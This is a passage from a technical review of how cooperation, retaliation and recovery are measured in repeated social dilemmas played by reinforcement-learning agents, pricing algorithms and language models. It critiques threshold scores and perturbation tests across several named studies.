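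For the hold-out test, Baker replaced one member of the group with a program that either always cooperated or always defected. The tested agent didn't play until the last round, when it played with this program for the first time. It defected against the defector much more often than against the cooperator, so it had learned something from watching. The test measures only one move, so it doesn't show how the agent would adjust if the program then behaved differently.

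In a second, harder test, the agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that partner play against a constant defector. Afterwards the first agent played both. Ideally it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. But the old partner had probably defected too, in retaliation, so a simple count of defections would have made it look untrustworthy. To judge the partner correctly, the first agent had to treat those defections as justified, as contrite tit-for-tat does. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the old partner than with the defector, but the results were far from perfect. They improved a great deal when the agents had trained with more of their own earlier versions.

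Baker also found reciprocity when only two agents played. But one comparison used a weak criterion for an agent that is supposed to adapt. A policy counted as reciprocal if, in ten-round games, it defected at least one more time against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator.

In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent more time with strangers. The agent, HOP, infers other agents' goals, uses those goals to predict their behaviour and searches for its best response. It updates its beliefs within and between episodes, and it adapted to unfamiliar agents with less experience than the comparison methods needed. Starting fresh with strangers is easier in one respect than an unannounced switch, because the agent has no trust in an earlier partner to give up.

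Pricing studies give the sharpest contrast between recovering from an error and adapting to a new partner. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, sellers returned to high prices after a forced price cut, but each had trained with the rival it faced in the test. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) examined whether such policies would still collude outside the setting in which they had trained. With new rivals, collusion consistently broke down and the sellers charged competitive prices. Limiting the strategies sellers could learn made collusion more robust, because it kept them from fitting their behaviour too closely to one rival.

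This could happen with frozen policies that are lists of responses to past prices. If one seller comes from a pair that settled on 1.74 and the other from a pair that settled on 1.82, each seller's normal price is unusual for the other. Each may respond with a price war, and their ways of ending it may not match. Each policy can return to cooperation, but only if the partner follows the same steps. Passing an error test with a training partner is therefore weak evidence that a policy would return to cooperation with any other partner.

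### When renewed cooperation is a mistake

In the most direct version of the test, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* had language models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a classical strategy, then replaced that strategy with another mid-game without telling the models. When a cooperative partner became a defector, the models' cooperation rate fell sharply by about 20%, then slowly rose again. When the partner became "competitive", mixing cooperation and defection, the rate swung up and down by about 5% before settling.

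The study calls the rise in cooperation after the switch to defection a recovery and interprets it as the model re-establishing a balanced response. "Recovery" is the wrong word, because the partner is still defecting and each additional act of cooperation lowers the model's payoff. The study also claims that the models keep cooperating at first and then learn that defection is best, but this would produce a gradual fall in cooperation, not a sharp fall followed by a rise.

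The same problem affects the study's measure of adaptation speed, the number of rounds "to recover post-switch", where fewer is better. If recovery means returning to the earlier cooperation rate, an agent that always cooperates gets the best possible score without adapting to its new partner, because its rate never drops.

The comparison with people, which had ten participants, is no more reliable. According to the abstract, the models adapted as well as people or better, but according to the introduction, they adapted worse. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt after a switch and people took 5.4. The text also reports that people cooperated more in the long run, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.

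The average payoff of 4.01 in the table also doesn't fit the 66.8% cooperation rate. With the stated rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points, even if the partner always cooperates. Unless the payoffs come from different rounds or use another scale, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

Some cooperation with a new defector can still be sensible. The partner may have defected by mistake several times in a row, or it may be willing to reform, and a player who never offers cooperation again will not find out. For this reason, generous tit-for-tat cooperates in a third of rounds against a constant defector. A rise from almost no cooperation to about that level could be a deliberate offer to cooperate. But if the models cooperated nearly all the time before the switch, they were still cooperating in about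 four rounds out of five after a fall of 20 percentage points, and the rate then rose.

An experimenter could test whether such a rise in cooperation is an offer or a lapse by continuing the game and varying how the partner replies. If the rise is an offer that tests whether the defector will now cooperate, the model should cooperate less when the partner ignores its offers and more when the partner accepts them. Mutual cooperation resumes only if the partner accepts.

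## Is a steady policy committed or merely unresponsive?

A policy that keeps cooperating after its partner starts defecting may be committed to an action, as always cooperate is. It may instead be committed to a rule that doesn't yet call for retaliation, like tit-for-two-tats after a single defection. Or it may have no commitment and just repeat its own last move, as Akin's Repeat does.

Commitment means keeping to an action or rule even when departing from it would earn more points at that moment. Always cooperate does this in every round. Tit-for-tat does it most clearly after a partner's mistake. If both players use tit-for-tat, retaliating starts an endless alternation of defections that forgiving would avoid. But a player who forgave every defection would invite more, so the threat of retaliation works only if the player carries it out even when that loses points. Repeat doesn't give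 up points for a later benefit in this way, because it continues its last action whether or not that earns more.

An experimenter can tell these policies apart by disturbing the partner's moves in one run and the agent's own move in another:

| Policy | The partner starts to defect in every round | The experimenter forces the agent to defect once, and the partner keeps cooperating |
|---|---|---|
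| Always cooperate | keeps cooperating | cooperates again at once |
| Tit-for-tat | defects from the next round | cooperates again at once |
| Repeat | keeps cooperating | keeps defecting |

A test that changes only the partner can't distinguish a policy that always cooperates from Repeat. In a game where agents see only part of the map, a policy may also keep cooperating because it never observed the defection.

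### The case for steadiness

The best evidence that steadiness helps a group comes from an experiment with people. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. For several days the first defection in a typical game came earlier and earlier, as backward induction predicts, but its timing stabilized after about a week. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who resisted this trend even when doing so significantly reduced their own payoffs. A learning model predicted that a large enough minority of them could sustain cooperation permanently among a majority of rational players.

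A steady partner can delay defection only if its cooperation is conditional. Suppose a player with Axelrod's payoffs faces a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and defects after it. Over ten rounds, the player earns 14 points by defecting from the start and 32 by cooperating until the last round, so it has good reason to wait. Against a partner who always cooperates, the player earns 50 points by defecting from the start and loses points by waiting. A steady partner therefore delays defection by committing to a rule that includes retaliation.

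Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried to reproduce the effect with language models. Five copies of a model played ten-round games with each other, and in some groups the prompt told two of the five to be resilient cooperators. The other three then cooperated about 9 percentage points more often in groups of "reasoning" models, but about 10 points less often in groups of ordinary instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models may have taken advantage of the steady players, though the cooperation rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

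The prompt in this experiment also gave the resilient cooperators a rule, which was to treat occasional defections as mistakes, punish a defection mildly and temporarily, and then try to restore cooperation. With all five models, they cooperated 4 to 24 points less in the mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of resilient cooperators. The rule calls for some reduction when others defect, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from following the rule and how much from failing to follow it.

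### The case for responsiveness

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives the most precise argument for responsiveness. It calls a nice strategy, one that never defects first, a "partner" if full cooperation between two players who use it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could earn more by changing strategy alone. Always cooperate is nice but not a partner, because an opponent earns more by defecting against it. The paper also shows that a strategy that reacts only to the last few rounds can be a partner even if its opponent remembers more. Lerer and Peysakhovich's IncentC score tests for much the same property in learned policies.

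Making a model more cooperative can weaken this protection. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, altered the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to make it act more agreeably. In a game scored in prison years instead of points, two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unaltered ones. But agreeable players consistently did badly for themselves. Against a partner that always defected, the alteration raised the median rate of cooperation from 0 to 44%.

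Ong and colleagues report that steering the model towards agreeableness raised its forgiveness rate from 0 to 75% and cut its retaliation rate from 100% to 25% against a partner that moved at random. Forgiveness was how often the model cooperated after the partner had returned to cooperation, and retaliation was how often it defected after the partner defected. The original model therefore cooperated in neither situation, and the agreeable one cooperated about 75% of the time in both. These are medians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that steering changed how often the model cooperated and not how it responded to the partner's last move.

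The agreeable model still treated a constant cooperator differently from a constant defector, since its median rate of defection against the cooperator was zero. It may have responded more to a partner's record over the whole game than to any single move.

### Separating the partner's influence from the agent's own

The four memory-one probabilities make it possible to measure responsiveness and inertia separately. As before, the agent's own move comes first, so p_CD is the probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated and its partner defected. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, use two main contrasts:

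reciprocity = ((p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD))/2

persistence = ((p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD))/2

Reciprocity is the average effect of the partner's last move, and persistence is the average effect of the agent's own. For a strategy that looks only at the partner's last move, reciprocity is the p − q that Wolfe and Plotkin use. A third contrast, matching, shows how far the effect of one player's move depends on the other's. On the same scale it is ((p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC))/2. The familiar strategies score as follows:

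| Strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay lose-shift scores zero on both main contrasts, although it responds to every move its partner makes. A defection by the partner makes it defect if it has just cooperated, and cooperate if it has just defected. These two effects are equal in size and opposite in direction, so they average to zero. The effect of its own last move likewise reverses depending on what the partner did. Yet this pattern allows two such players to return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

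An agent with a reciprocity of zero may therefore still respond to its partner. This matters especially for learned policies. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses two learning agents that have one round of memory and rarely explore. In this setting, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are the only deterministic strategies that can be best responses to themselves. None has a reciprocity above 0.5, so a test that required a value near 1 would reject all three, including win-stay lose-shift, which recovers best.

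Researchers sometimes compare only p_CD and p_DC, because in those two rounds the players did different things. But subtracting the formula for reciprocity from the formula for persistence gives

((p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) − (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD))/2 = p_CD − p_DC.

The difference therefore mixes the two influences and doesn't measure reciprocity. An agent with a reciprocity of 0.2 and a persistence of 0.7 cooperates far more often after CD than after DC. This is because it mostly repeats its own last move, although it also cooperates more when its partner has just cooperated. Judged by the difference alone, it would seem to reward defection and punish cooperation.

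Leaving out the agent's own move causes a different error. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) sorts models by how often they cooperate after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. If half the pairs in a group of Repeat players start with mutual cooperation and half with mutual defection, the players cooperate in 100% of rounds after a partner's cooperation and in 0% after a partner's defection. They all count as strict reciprocators, although none responds to its partner. The four probabilities would not reveal this either, because CD and DC never occur unless someone disturbs the games.

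### Five language models that mostly repeat themselves

Han and colleagues applied the contrasts to five commercial language models. Each played ten-round games against a copy of itself, and the prompt announced the number of rounds. The experiment varied the size of the payoffs, the language of the prompt and a line telling each player that it was cooperative or selfish. The models played 10,000 games in total, making 200,000 decisions.

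| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 |

The 95% intervals extend less than 0.02 either way. Persistence is larger than reciprocity in all five models, and also in a sixth reported only in the appendix. Reciprocity is still positive in four of the five, so Han and colleagues claim only that persistence is stronger, not that the models are unresponsive to their partners. They also warn that ten rounds are too few to identify a strategy, that different models never played each other, and that the contrasts don't show what causes the behaviour.

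Claude is a close case, since its persistence exceeds its reciprocity by 0.046, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.092, in a stricter analysis that groups related games. If matching is on the same scale as persistence and reciprocity, adding it to reciprocity gives the effect of the partner's move after the agent has cooperated, and subtracting it from reciprocity gives the effect after the agent has defected. For Claude these effects are about 0.42 and 0.07, so it responds to its partner quite strongly after cooperating and hardly at all after defecting.

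People often behave like this too, a pattern known as moody conditional cooperation. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues attribute it to simple learning from rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016). Horita, Takezawa and colleagues tested that explanation in experiments with people in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). Such a learner may not need to watch its partner. For example, with Axelrod's payoffs, a player who repeats any move that earned at least 3 points and changes any move that earned less is playing win-stay lose-shift, yet it responds to its partner's behaviour only through its own score.

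The high persistence of the other models is harder to interpret, because the estimates pool players with different instructions. Suppose that half of all players cooperate in 90% of rounds and the other half in 10%, regardless of past moves. A player who has just cooperated probably belongs to the cooperative half, so its chance of cooperating again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a defection, the chance is 18%. The estimated persistence is the difference, 0.64, even though no player's move depends on the previous one.

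When average cooperation is near one half, as here, this spurious persistence equals the square of the gap between the two groups. Qwen cooperated more when told to be selfish, with a gap of 91 percentage points at the two smallest payoff scales and an average of 68 points at the other eight. Over all ten scales, the instructions alone could produce a persistence of about 0.54, out of the 0.75 that Han and colleagues measured. Claude's gap of about 21 points would produce only about 0.04, but that is nearly all of the margin by which its persistence exceeds its reciprocity.

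Data from people have the same problem. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a study of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice, 25% to 45% of players almost always defected or almost always cooperated. A pooled estimate for such a group would show persistence even if everyone else followed tit-for-tat.

Forcing the agent's moves at random would remove the confusion, because a forced move carries no information about what sort of player made it. In the example above, the cooperative half would still cooperate 90% of the time after a forced defection, and persistence would fall to zero. Experimenters can do this easily with language models by editing the history of play in the prompt. It would also produce enough CD and DC rounds. For some of their analyses, Han and colleagues had to drop 38 of the 250 combinations of model, payoff scale and language because at least one of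 the four outcomes occurred fewer than thirty times.

### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung and colleagues instead controlled the partner. Five open-weight language models, each with at most 12 billion parameters, played 30-round games against four fixed strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The stronger extortioner defects in the first round and never cooperates right after the agent defects. When the agent cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in the next round with a probability of only 0.69 or 0.54, depending on its own last move. The generous partners cooperate in the first round and whenever the agent has just cooperated, and they forgive some defections.

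SODE scores each model on two measures. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the generous partners minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop is p_CC − p_CD, which is how much less often the model cooperates after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Regime discrimination | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
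| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The top three are reasoning models. Jung and colleagues conclude that such models adapt to their partners, while instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate. The averages support this, but Olmo, a reasoning model, scored lower than Gemma on both measures. With three models in one group and two in the other, the difference could easily come from the particular models chosen.

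The drop after betrayal has the advantage of holding the agent's own move fixed, since the agent cooperated in both CC and CD. It equals reciprocity plus matching, so win-stay lose-shift correctly gets the full score of 1. But grim trigger also gets 1, because the measure covers the start of retaliation but not the return to cooperation. Always cooperate and Repeat both get 0.

A score near zero with these partners doesn't necessarily mean the agent is making a mistake. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates with the stronger extortioner earns about 1.9 points per round, and one that always defects earns 1. The extortioner earns about 3.7 from the cooperator, so the arrangement is unfair, but the agent would lose nearly half its points by refusing it. Against the milder extortioner, the agent earns about 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Jung and colleagues found that reasoning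 models facing extortion ended up close to mutual defection, with low payoffs for both sides.

Retaliating against an extortioner makes sense as a commitment to a rule, because a partner that can learn may stop extorting once extortion stops earning it more. SODE's partners can't learn, so the models that retaliated earned less and had no chance of changing their partners' behavior. For the same reason, a model that kept cooperating may have been passive, or it may have correctly worked out that cooperation earned more. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter could add a partner that becomes fair after enough refusals, as the reformable partner in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma does after punishment.

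A further experiment shows that Qwen3 could respond better than it usually did. In its written reasoning, the model often calculated the payoffs for a single round and concluded that it should defect. Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the game. Regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous partners. The drop in cooperation after betrayal hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.91, so the reminder did not make Qwen3 more tolerant of betrayal. One summary in the paper compares 0.80 and 0.91 with the averages for all three reasoning models, 0.29 and 0.49, which makes the effect look much larger. The added sentence barely changed Llama's scores.

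### Checking whether the agents noticed

A model's written reasoning can suggest that its steady cooperation is deliberate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that language models that cooperate consistently "do not cooperate passively". Its example is Llama-4-Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other. When the model could see only the last two rounds, it weighed the gain from undercutting against the risk of punishment. When it could see 80 rounds, it mentioned tit-for-tat as a possible strategy and decided to maintain the status quo. This is evidence that the model considered its partner's likely response, but weaker evidence that it was committed to retaliating, because a model can describe tit-for-tat without following it when a partner defects.

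Most agents trained by reinforcement learning don't write down their reasons, so experimenters must judge them by their behaviour. Melting Pot includes a useful control for this in a game called Territory. Players paint walls in their own colour and earn rewards from the walls they hold once the paint dries. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player permanently and free all of its walls. In the Inside Out version, five players start at the edge of a maze and need some tacit agreement about borders.

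In scenario 2, four of the tested agents share the maze with a bot that does nothing. They can divide the territory among four players instead of five, an average gain of 25% each, but they may fight over the idle bot's share. A group that scores well may have divided the extra territory peacefully, or its members may never have noticed that one player was idle, in which case the disturbance didn't test them.

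Scenario 3 puts one tested agent in the maze with four idle bots. Nobody competes for the walls, so an agent that recognises the opportunity can earn a very high reward. Agapiou and colleagues say that if a population does well in scenario 2 but badly in scenario 3, it probably just failed to respond to the idle player. If it does well in both, its scenario 2 score is better evidence that it can cope with such a disturbance. The Rooms version of the game has the same pair of scenarios with nine players. The Open version has similar scenarios, but its scenario with only idle bots is meant to test whether the agent understands how to earn rewards.

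Scenario 3 is an imperfect control. Success there shows that an agent can exploit inactivity when the entire map is quiet, but the same agent may miss one idle player among three active ones in scenario 2. A low score in scenario 3 is also ambiguous, because the agent could have overlooked the inactivity or learned never to claim more than its usual share. Recordings of scenario 2 could help settle both points. If the agents claim walls near the idle bot that they leave alone when an active player is there, they have noticed the difference, whatever their score.

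## Where threshold scores and perturbation tests disagree

Five standard strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show how far a threshold score and a perturbation test can diverge. Suppose each strategy first plays a copy of itself. It then plays a partner that cooperates at first, defects every round for a while, and finally goes back to cooperating every round. The table gives the long-run share of rounds in which each strategy cooperates.

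| Strategy | With a copy, no errors | With a copy, very rare errors | While the partner defects | After the partner cooperates again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five pass any threshold on cooperation in error-free self-play. Together, the other columns distinguish all five, but no single column does.

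The same thing happens in a larger set of strategies. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists all 16 memory-one strategies that never choose at random. Eight of them cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they score perfectly with a copy of themselves if they also open with cooperation. When very rare errors are introduced, three of the eight still cooperate all the time, two cooperate three quarters of the time, two cooperate half the time, and grim trigger stops cooperating altogether.

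Adding errors to self-play is not enough either, because such a test would give top marks to all three strategies that keep cooperating: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that defects only after mutual defection. If this last strategy starts by cooperating, a constant defector can exploit it in every round, because mutual defection never occurs. Murase and colleagues report that it and always cooperate are never stable, while win-stay lose-shift is stable if cooperation benefits the partner at least twice as much as it costs the cooperator.

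### One round more or less

The entry for win-stay lose-shift is "1 or 0" because the value depends on how many rounds the partner defects. The agent cooperates in the first of these rounds, then alternates between defecting and cooperating until the partner stops defecting.

If the partner defects for 20 rounds and then returns to cooperating, the agent is about to cooperate too, so both earn 3 points and the agent keeps cooperating. If the partner defects for 21 rounds, the agent is about to defect when the partner returns, so it earns 5 points and goes on defecting for good. According to Zagorsky and colleagues, once tit-for-tat is defecting, it cooperates again only after its partner cooperates, whereas win-stay lose-shift does so only after its partner defects. A partner that starts cooperating just as the agent is about to defect therefore no longer provides the defection that would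 make the agent cooperate again.

An experimenter who always used 20 rounds would report a full return to cooperation, and one who always used 21 would report permanent exploitation. Experimenters therefore have to vary the switch time. They also have to report each run separately, because the average over many switch times would be 50%, the same as for an agent that tosses a coin in every round.

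Learned policies can depend on timing in less regular ways. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tests simulated sellers by forcing one down to the competitive price once, at step 350,000. The exact step hardly matters if the sellers have settled on constant prices, but if their prices move in a cycle, the intervention tests only one point in that cycle.

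The length of the disturbance can also matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), sellers facing changing demand kept their prices low after a deviation until play reached certain restart points, then quickly raised them again. Whether a longer deviation was profitable depended partly on chance, so the result of one forced deviation would be weak evidence of whether these sellers deter undercutting.

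### A threshold that is too strict

A policy that responds well can also score below a threshold. As the calculation for noisy play showed, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare their errors are, so their score eventually falls below any threshold above one half.

Whether a pair is labelled cooperative then depends on the length of the run. With 1% errors and a cut-off of 75%, a tit-for-tat pair averages 81% cooperation over 50 rounds, which passes, but only 71% over 100 rounds, which fails. The partner matters even more. At the same error rate, tit-for-tat cooperates in the long run in 50% of rounds with a copy of itself, 94% with generous tit-for-tat and 98% with a partner that intends to cooperate every time.

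The low score is correct for the pair, which loses half of its cooperation, but it is a mistake to treat it as a property of each policy. A perturbation test in self-play would also find that the pair doesn't recover, so an experimenter who tested policies only against copies of themselves could make the same mistake with either method. Changing the partner shows that tit-for-tat will cooperate with any partner that ends the exchange of retaliation.

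### Thresholds inside recovery tests

Perturbation tests also have cut-offs, because to report a recovery time, the experimenter must decide how close to normal counts as recovered. Suppose a shock cuts the welfare of two groups to 40% of normal. Group A then gains 5 percentage points per step for ten steps, but only 0.1 points per step after that. Group B gains 2 points per step until it returns to normal.

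| | Steps to reach 90% | Steps to reach 95% | Welfare lost in the first 30 steps | Welfare lost in the first 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 60 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Group B | 25 | 28 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The last two columns express the loss in steps of normal welfare. Group A recovers in less than half the time if the cut-off is 90%, but takes more than twice as long if it is 95%. An experimenter who stops watching after 50 steps will record no recovery for A at the 95% cut-off. Adding up the lost welfare removes the need for a cut-off, but the result still depends on the window, since A looks far better over 30 steps and only slightly better over 100. The resilience score of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also depends on the window, because the experimenter sets the end of the recovery period.

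Soil researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance*, Todman, Fraser and colleagues (2016) studied how soils respond to shocks such as heat. They separate four things that people call resilience: how fully a function returns to its reference level, how long it takes to settle, how fast it changes, and how much is lost in total. In one of their examples, the curve that settles sooner also settles further from normal, so either curve could count as more resilient. They call the definition of "return" subjective and use a standard of about 95%. Their settling time ends when the function reaches any new steady level, so a group that quickly settled into mutual defection would get a short settling time.

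The way an analyst finds the start and end of a disruption can matter as much as the cut-off. In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) present a program that calculates many resilience measures from one performance curve, and apply it to four machine-learning systems that identify gases in a pipeline. One system was never retrained, and its accuracy declined over time, always staying below 80%. It still scored highest for improving from one disruption to the next, and its score almost doubled when they used another method to locate the disruptions. The system designed to keep adapting scored lowest with the first method. With the second, it had only one disruption, so it had no score. These tests didn't involve cooperation, but any resilience measure that rewards improvement between disruptions could produce similar results.

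Tests for retaliation also use time windows. *Impact of Price Inflation* counts a case as supporting cooperation if the other seller lowers its price within five steps of the forced cut. If a seller's price had a one-in-five chance of falling at each step for unrelated reasons, the seller would pass this test 67% of the time.

A comparison with undisturbed play would expose such a seller. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares a seller's discounted profit over the 100 periods after a forced deviation with what it would have earned without deviating. This also distinguishes retaliation from deterrence. About 20% of the simulations in which deviating was profitable still showed a pattern of punishment and return, but the punishment was too weak to make the deviation unprofitable.

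Pricing strategies can produce the full pattern expected of punishment without being in equilibrium or designed to punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reviews earlier research in which this happened. After a deviation, the rival cut its price, prices recovered, and the deviation didn't pay. Showing that no deviation pays requires checking all of them. Doing this by listing every strategy was possible with two prices, but not with the 15 that Calvano and colleagues used.

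For a frozen rival with a short memory, an experimenter can calculate the best reply directly, as Calvano and colleagues did. For a large network, the nearest substitute is to train a new selfish agent against the frozen policy, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with amTFT. This can show that the policy is exploitable but can't rule it out, because a new agent that finds no exploit may just have failed to learn.

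### When returning to cooperation costs points

In the test at the start of this section, the partner eventually cooperates whatever the agent does. An agent earns the most against such a partner by defecting for ever, so scoring agents by reward favours those that never return to cooperation. The next table shows what each agent earns with Axelrod's payoffs in the 20 rounds after the partner starts cooperating again, and the results if the partner instead cooperates for two rounds and then plays tit-for-tat.

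| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 62 | 62 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift, after 20 defections | 60 | 60 |
| Win-stay lose-shift, after 21 defections | 100 | 46 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 28 |

Grim trigger ties for the highest score against the unconditional partner because it never forgives, but it comes last against the partner that retaliates. An experimenter who scored cooperation instead of reward would rank it last in both cases, but would penalise it for making the choice that earns the most reward against the unconditional partner. Returning to cooperation is worthwhile only with the partner that retaliates.

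The two opening rounds of cooperation also matter. If the partner cooperated only once before copying the agent, a tit-for-tat agent would defect in that round and the two would then take turns defecting. The agent would earn 50 points, and the test would record a failure to recover that the partner caused as much as the agent did.

Measuring the partner's reward as well would reveal exploitation. The unconditional cooperator earns nothing against grim trigger but 57 points against tit-for-tat. Agapiou and colleagues make the agent's own reward the main score in Melting Pot, partly because the group's total is useless in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But they suggest the partners' average reward as a secondary measure of whether the tested agents harm them.

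### Disturbances the agents never trained for

A forced error can put a policy in a situation that never came up in training. If cooperation doesn't return, the policy may be unforgiving, or it may have no useful response to that situation. In Harvest, for instance, an agent that has always trained with a full orchard might wander aimlessly after a shock, which might let the apples regrow.

An experimenter can check whether the agents are responding to the breach by starting them in the same positions, with the same number of apples left, but with no defection in their memories. If they cooperate there but not after a real breach, they are responding to the breach. If they fail to cooperate in both cases, the failure reflects a gap in their training, which may still matter in use but is not evidence of retaliation.

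Comparisons between kinds of agent are especially prone to this problem. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues say their reinforcement-learning agents scored better after apples vanished because they had met many different apple counts in training. The GPT-4 agents had no training in the game, so some of the difference in resilience may come from the reinforcement-learning agents' experience with sparse orchards.

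Training agents on the same disturbance used in the test would make every situation familiar, but the test might then measure only how well they had practised for it. Melting Pot offers a reasonable compromise by testing agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar game, so a failure is more likely to come from the partner's behaviour than from an unfamiliar map.

### When a threshold is enough

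A threshold, or the score behind it, is enough when the question is about many policies rather than any single one. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained from a larger store of past experience defected less in both Gathering and Wolfpack. They could establish this trend without knowing how each agent would respond to a betrayal.

Some wrong labels don't matter much here either. Suppose that 20% of agents from one environment and 70% from another are really aggressive, and that the threshold mislabels one agent in ten in each. The measured shares would be 26% and 66%, so the difference would shrink from 50 points to 40 but remain clear. The conclusion would be doubtful only if mislabelling were much more common in one of the environments, as it could be if agents there never learned to aim.

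A threshold also works as a first filter. If a policy hardly ever cooperates with anyone, it has no cooperation to regain, so the experimenter can skip the recovery test.

Thresholds are also useful for deciding whether a game is a social dilemma. *SocialJax*, like the work it builds on, needs only two separate sets of policies and their average rewards when they play together. But the result can depend on how the "cooperators" respond to defection. Take 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with always defect as the defecting policy:

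| Cooperative policy | R | S | T | P | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 0 | 250 | 50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 49 | 54 | 50 | Stag Hunt |

Both cooperative policies pass any threshold in self-play. However, tit-for-tat removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator, because a defector can do so only once. The remaining incentive to defect, fear of being exploited, is worth one point, which might be too small to show that the game is a dilemma in a noisy experiment.

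This is unlikely to have affected Gathering, where Leibo and colleagues say that the peaceful player in a mixed pair doesn't try to remove its rival. In other games, a value of S close to P may mean that the cooperators are retaliating. The experimenter should then report that possibility, or describe the temptation in the game itself by using cooperators that don't retaliate.

### Studies that use both

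No published study seems to classify learned policies in a social dilemma by a threshold, run a recovery test on the same policies and count how often the two results disagree. One may exist under other terms, since economists, biologists and machine learning researchers describe such tests differently.

Morri and colleagues came fairly close to comparing threshold scores with perturbation tests. They measured how much their agents cooperated and how a selfish learner responded to their switching agent, but they did not then disturb the cooperating pair to see if it recovered. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared rewards in self-play with responses to fixed partners, but they also did not measure whether cooperation returned. Calvano and colleagues reported both the level of collusion and the recovery from a forced price cut for the same sellers, but they treated the level as a continuous score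 and did not test whether sellers above and below a cut-off recovered differently.

We therefore don't know how often the two methods disagree about trained agents. The five strategies show that the methods can disagree completely, but training may produce some of these strategies far more often than others.

### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge a perturbation test only if the report includes the following:

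- Results from the same episodes without the disturbance, and ideally with a harmless one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which price wars followed price rises as well as price cuts. A test with cuts alone would make that look like a response to being undercut.
- Results for simple reference policies, at least always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. If always defect or grim trigger gets the best score, the test is probably not measuring the return to cooperation.
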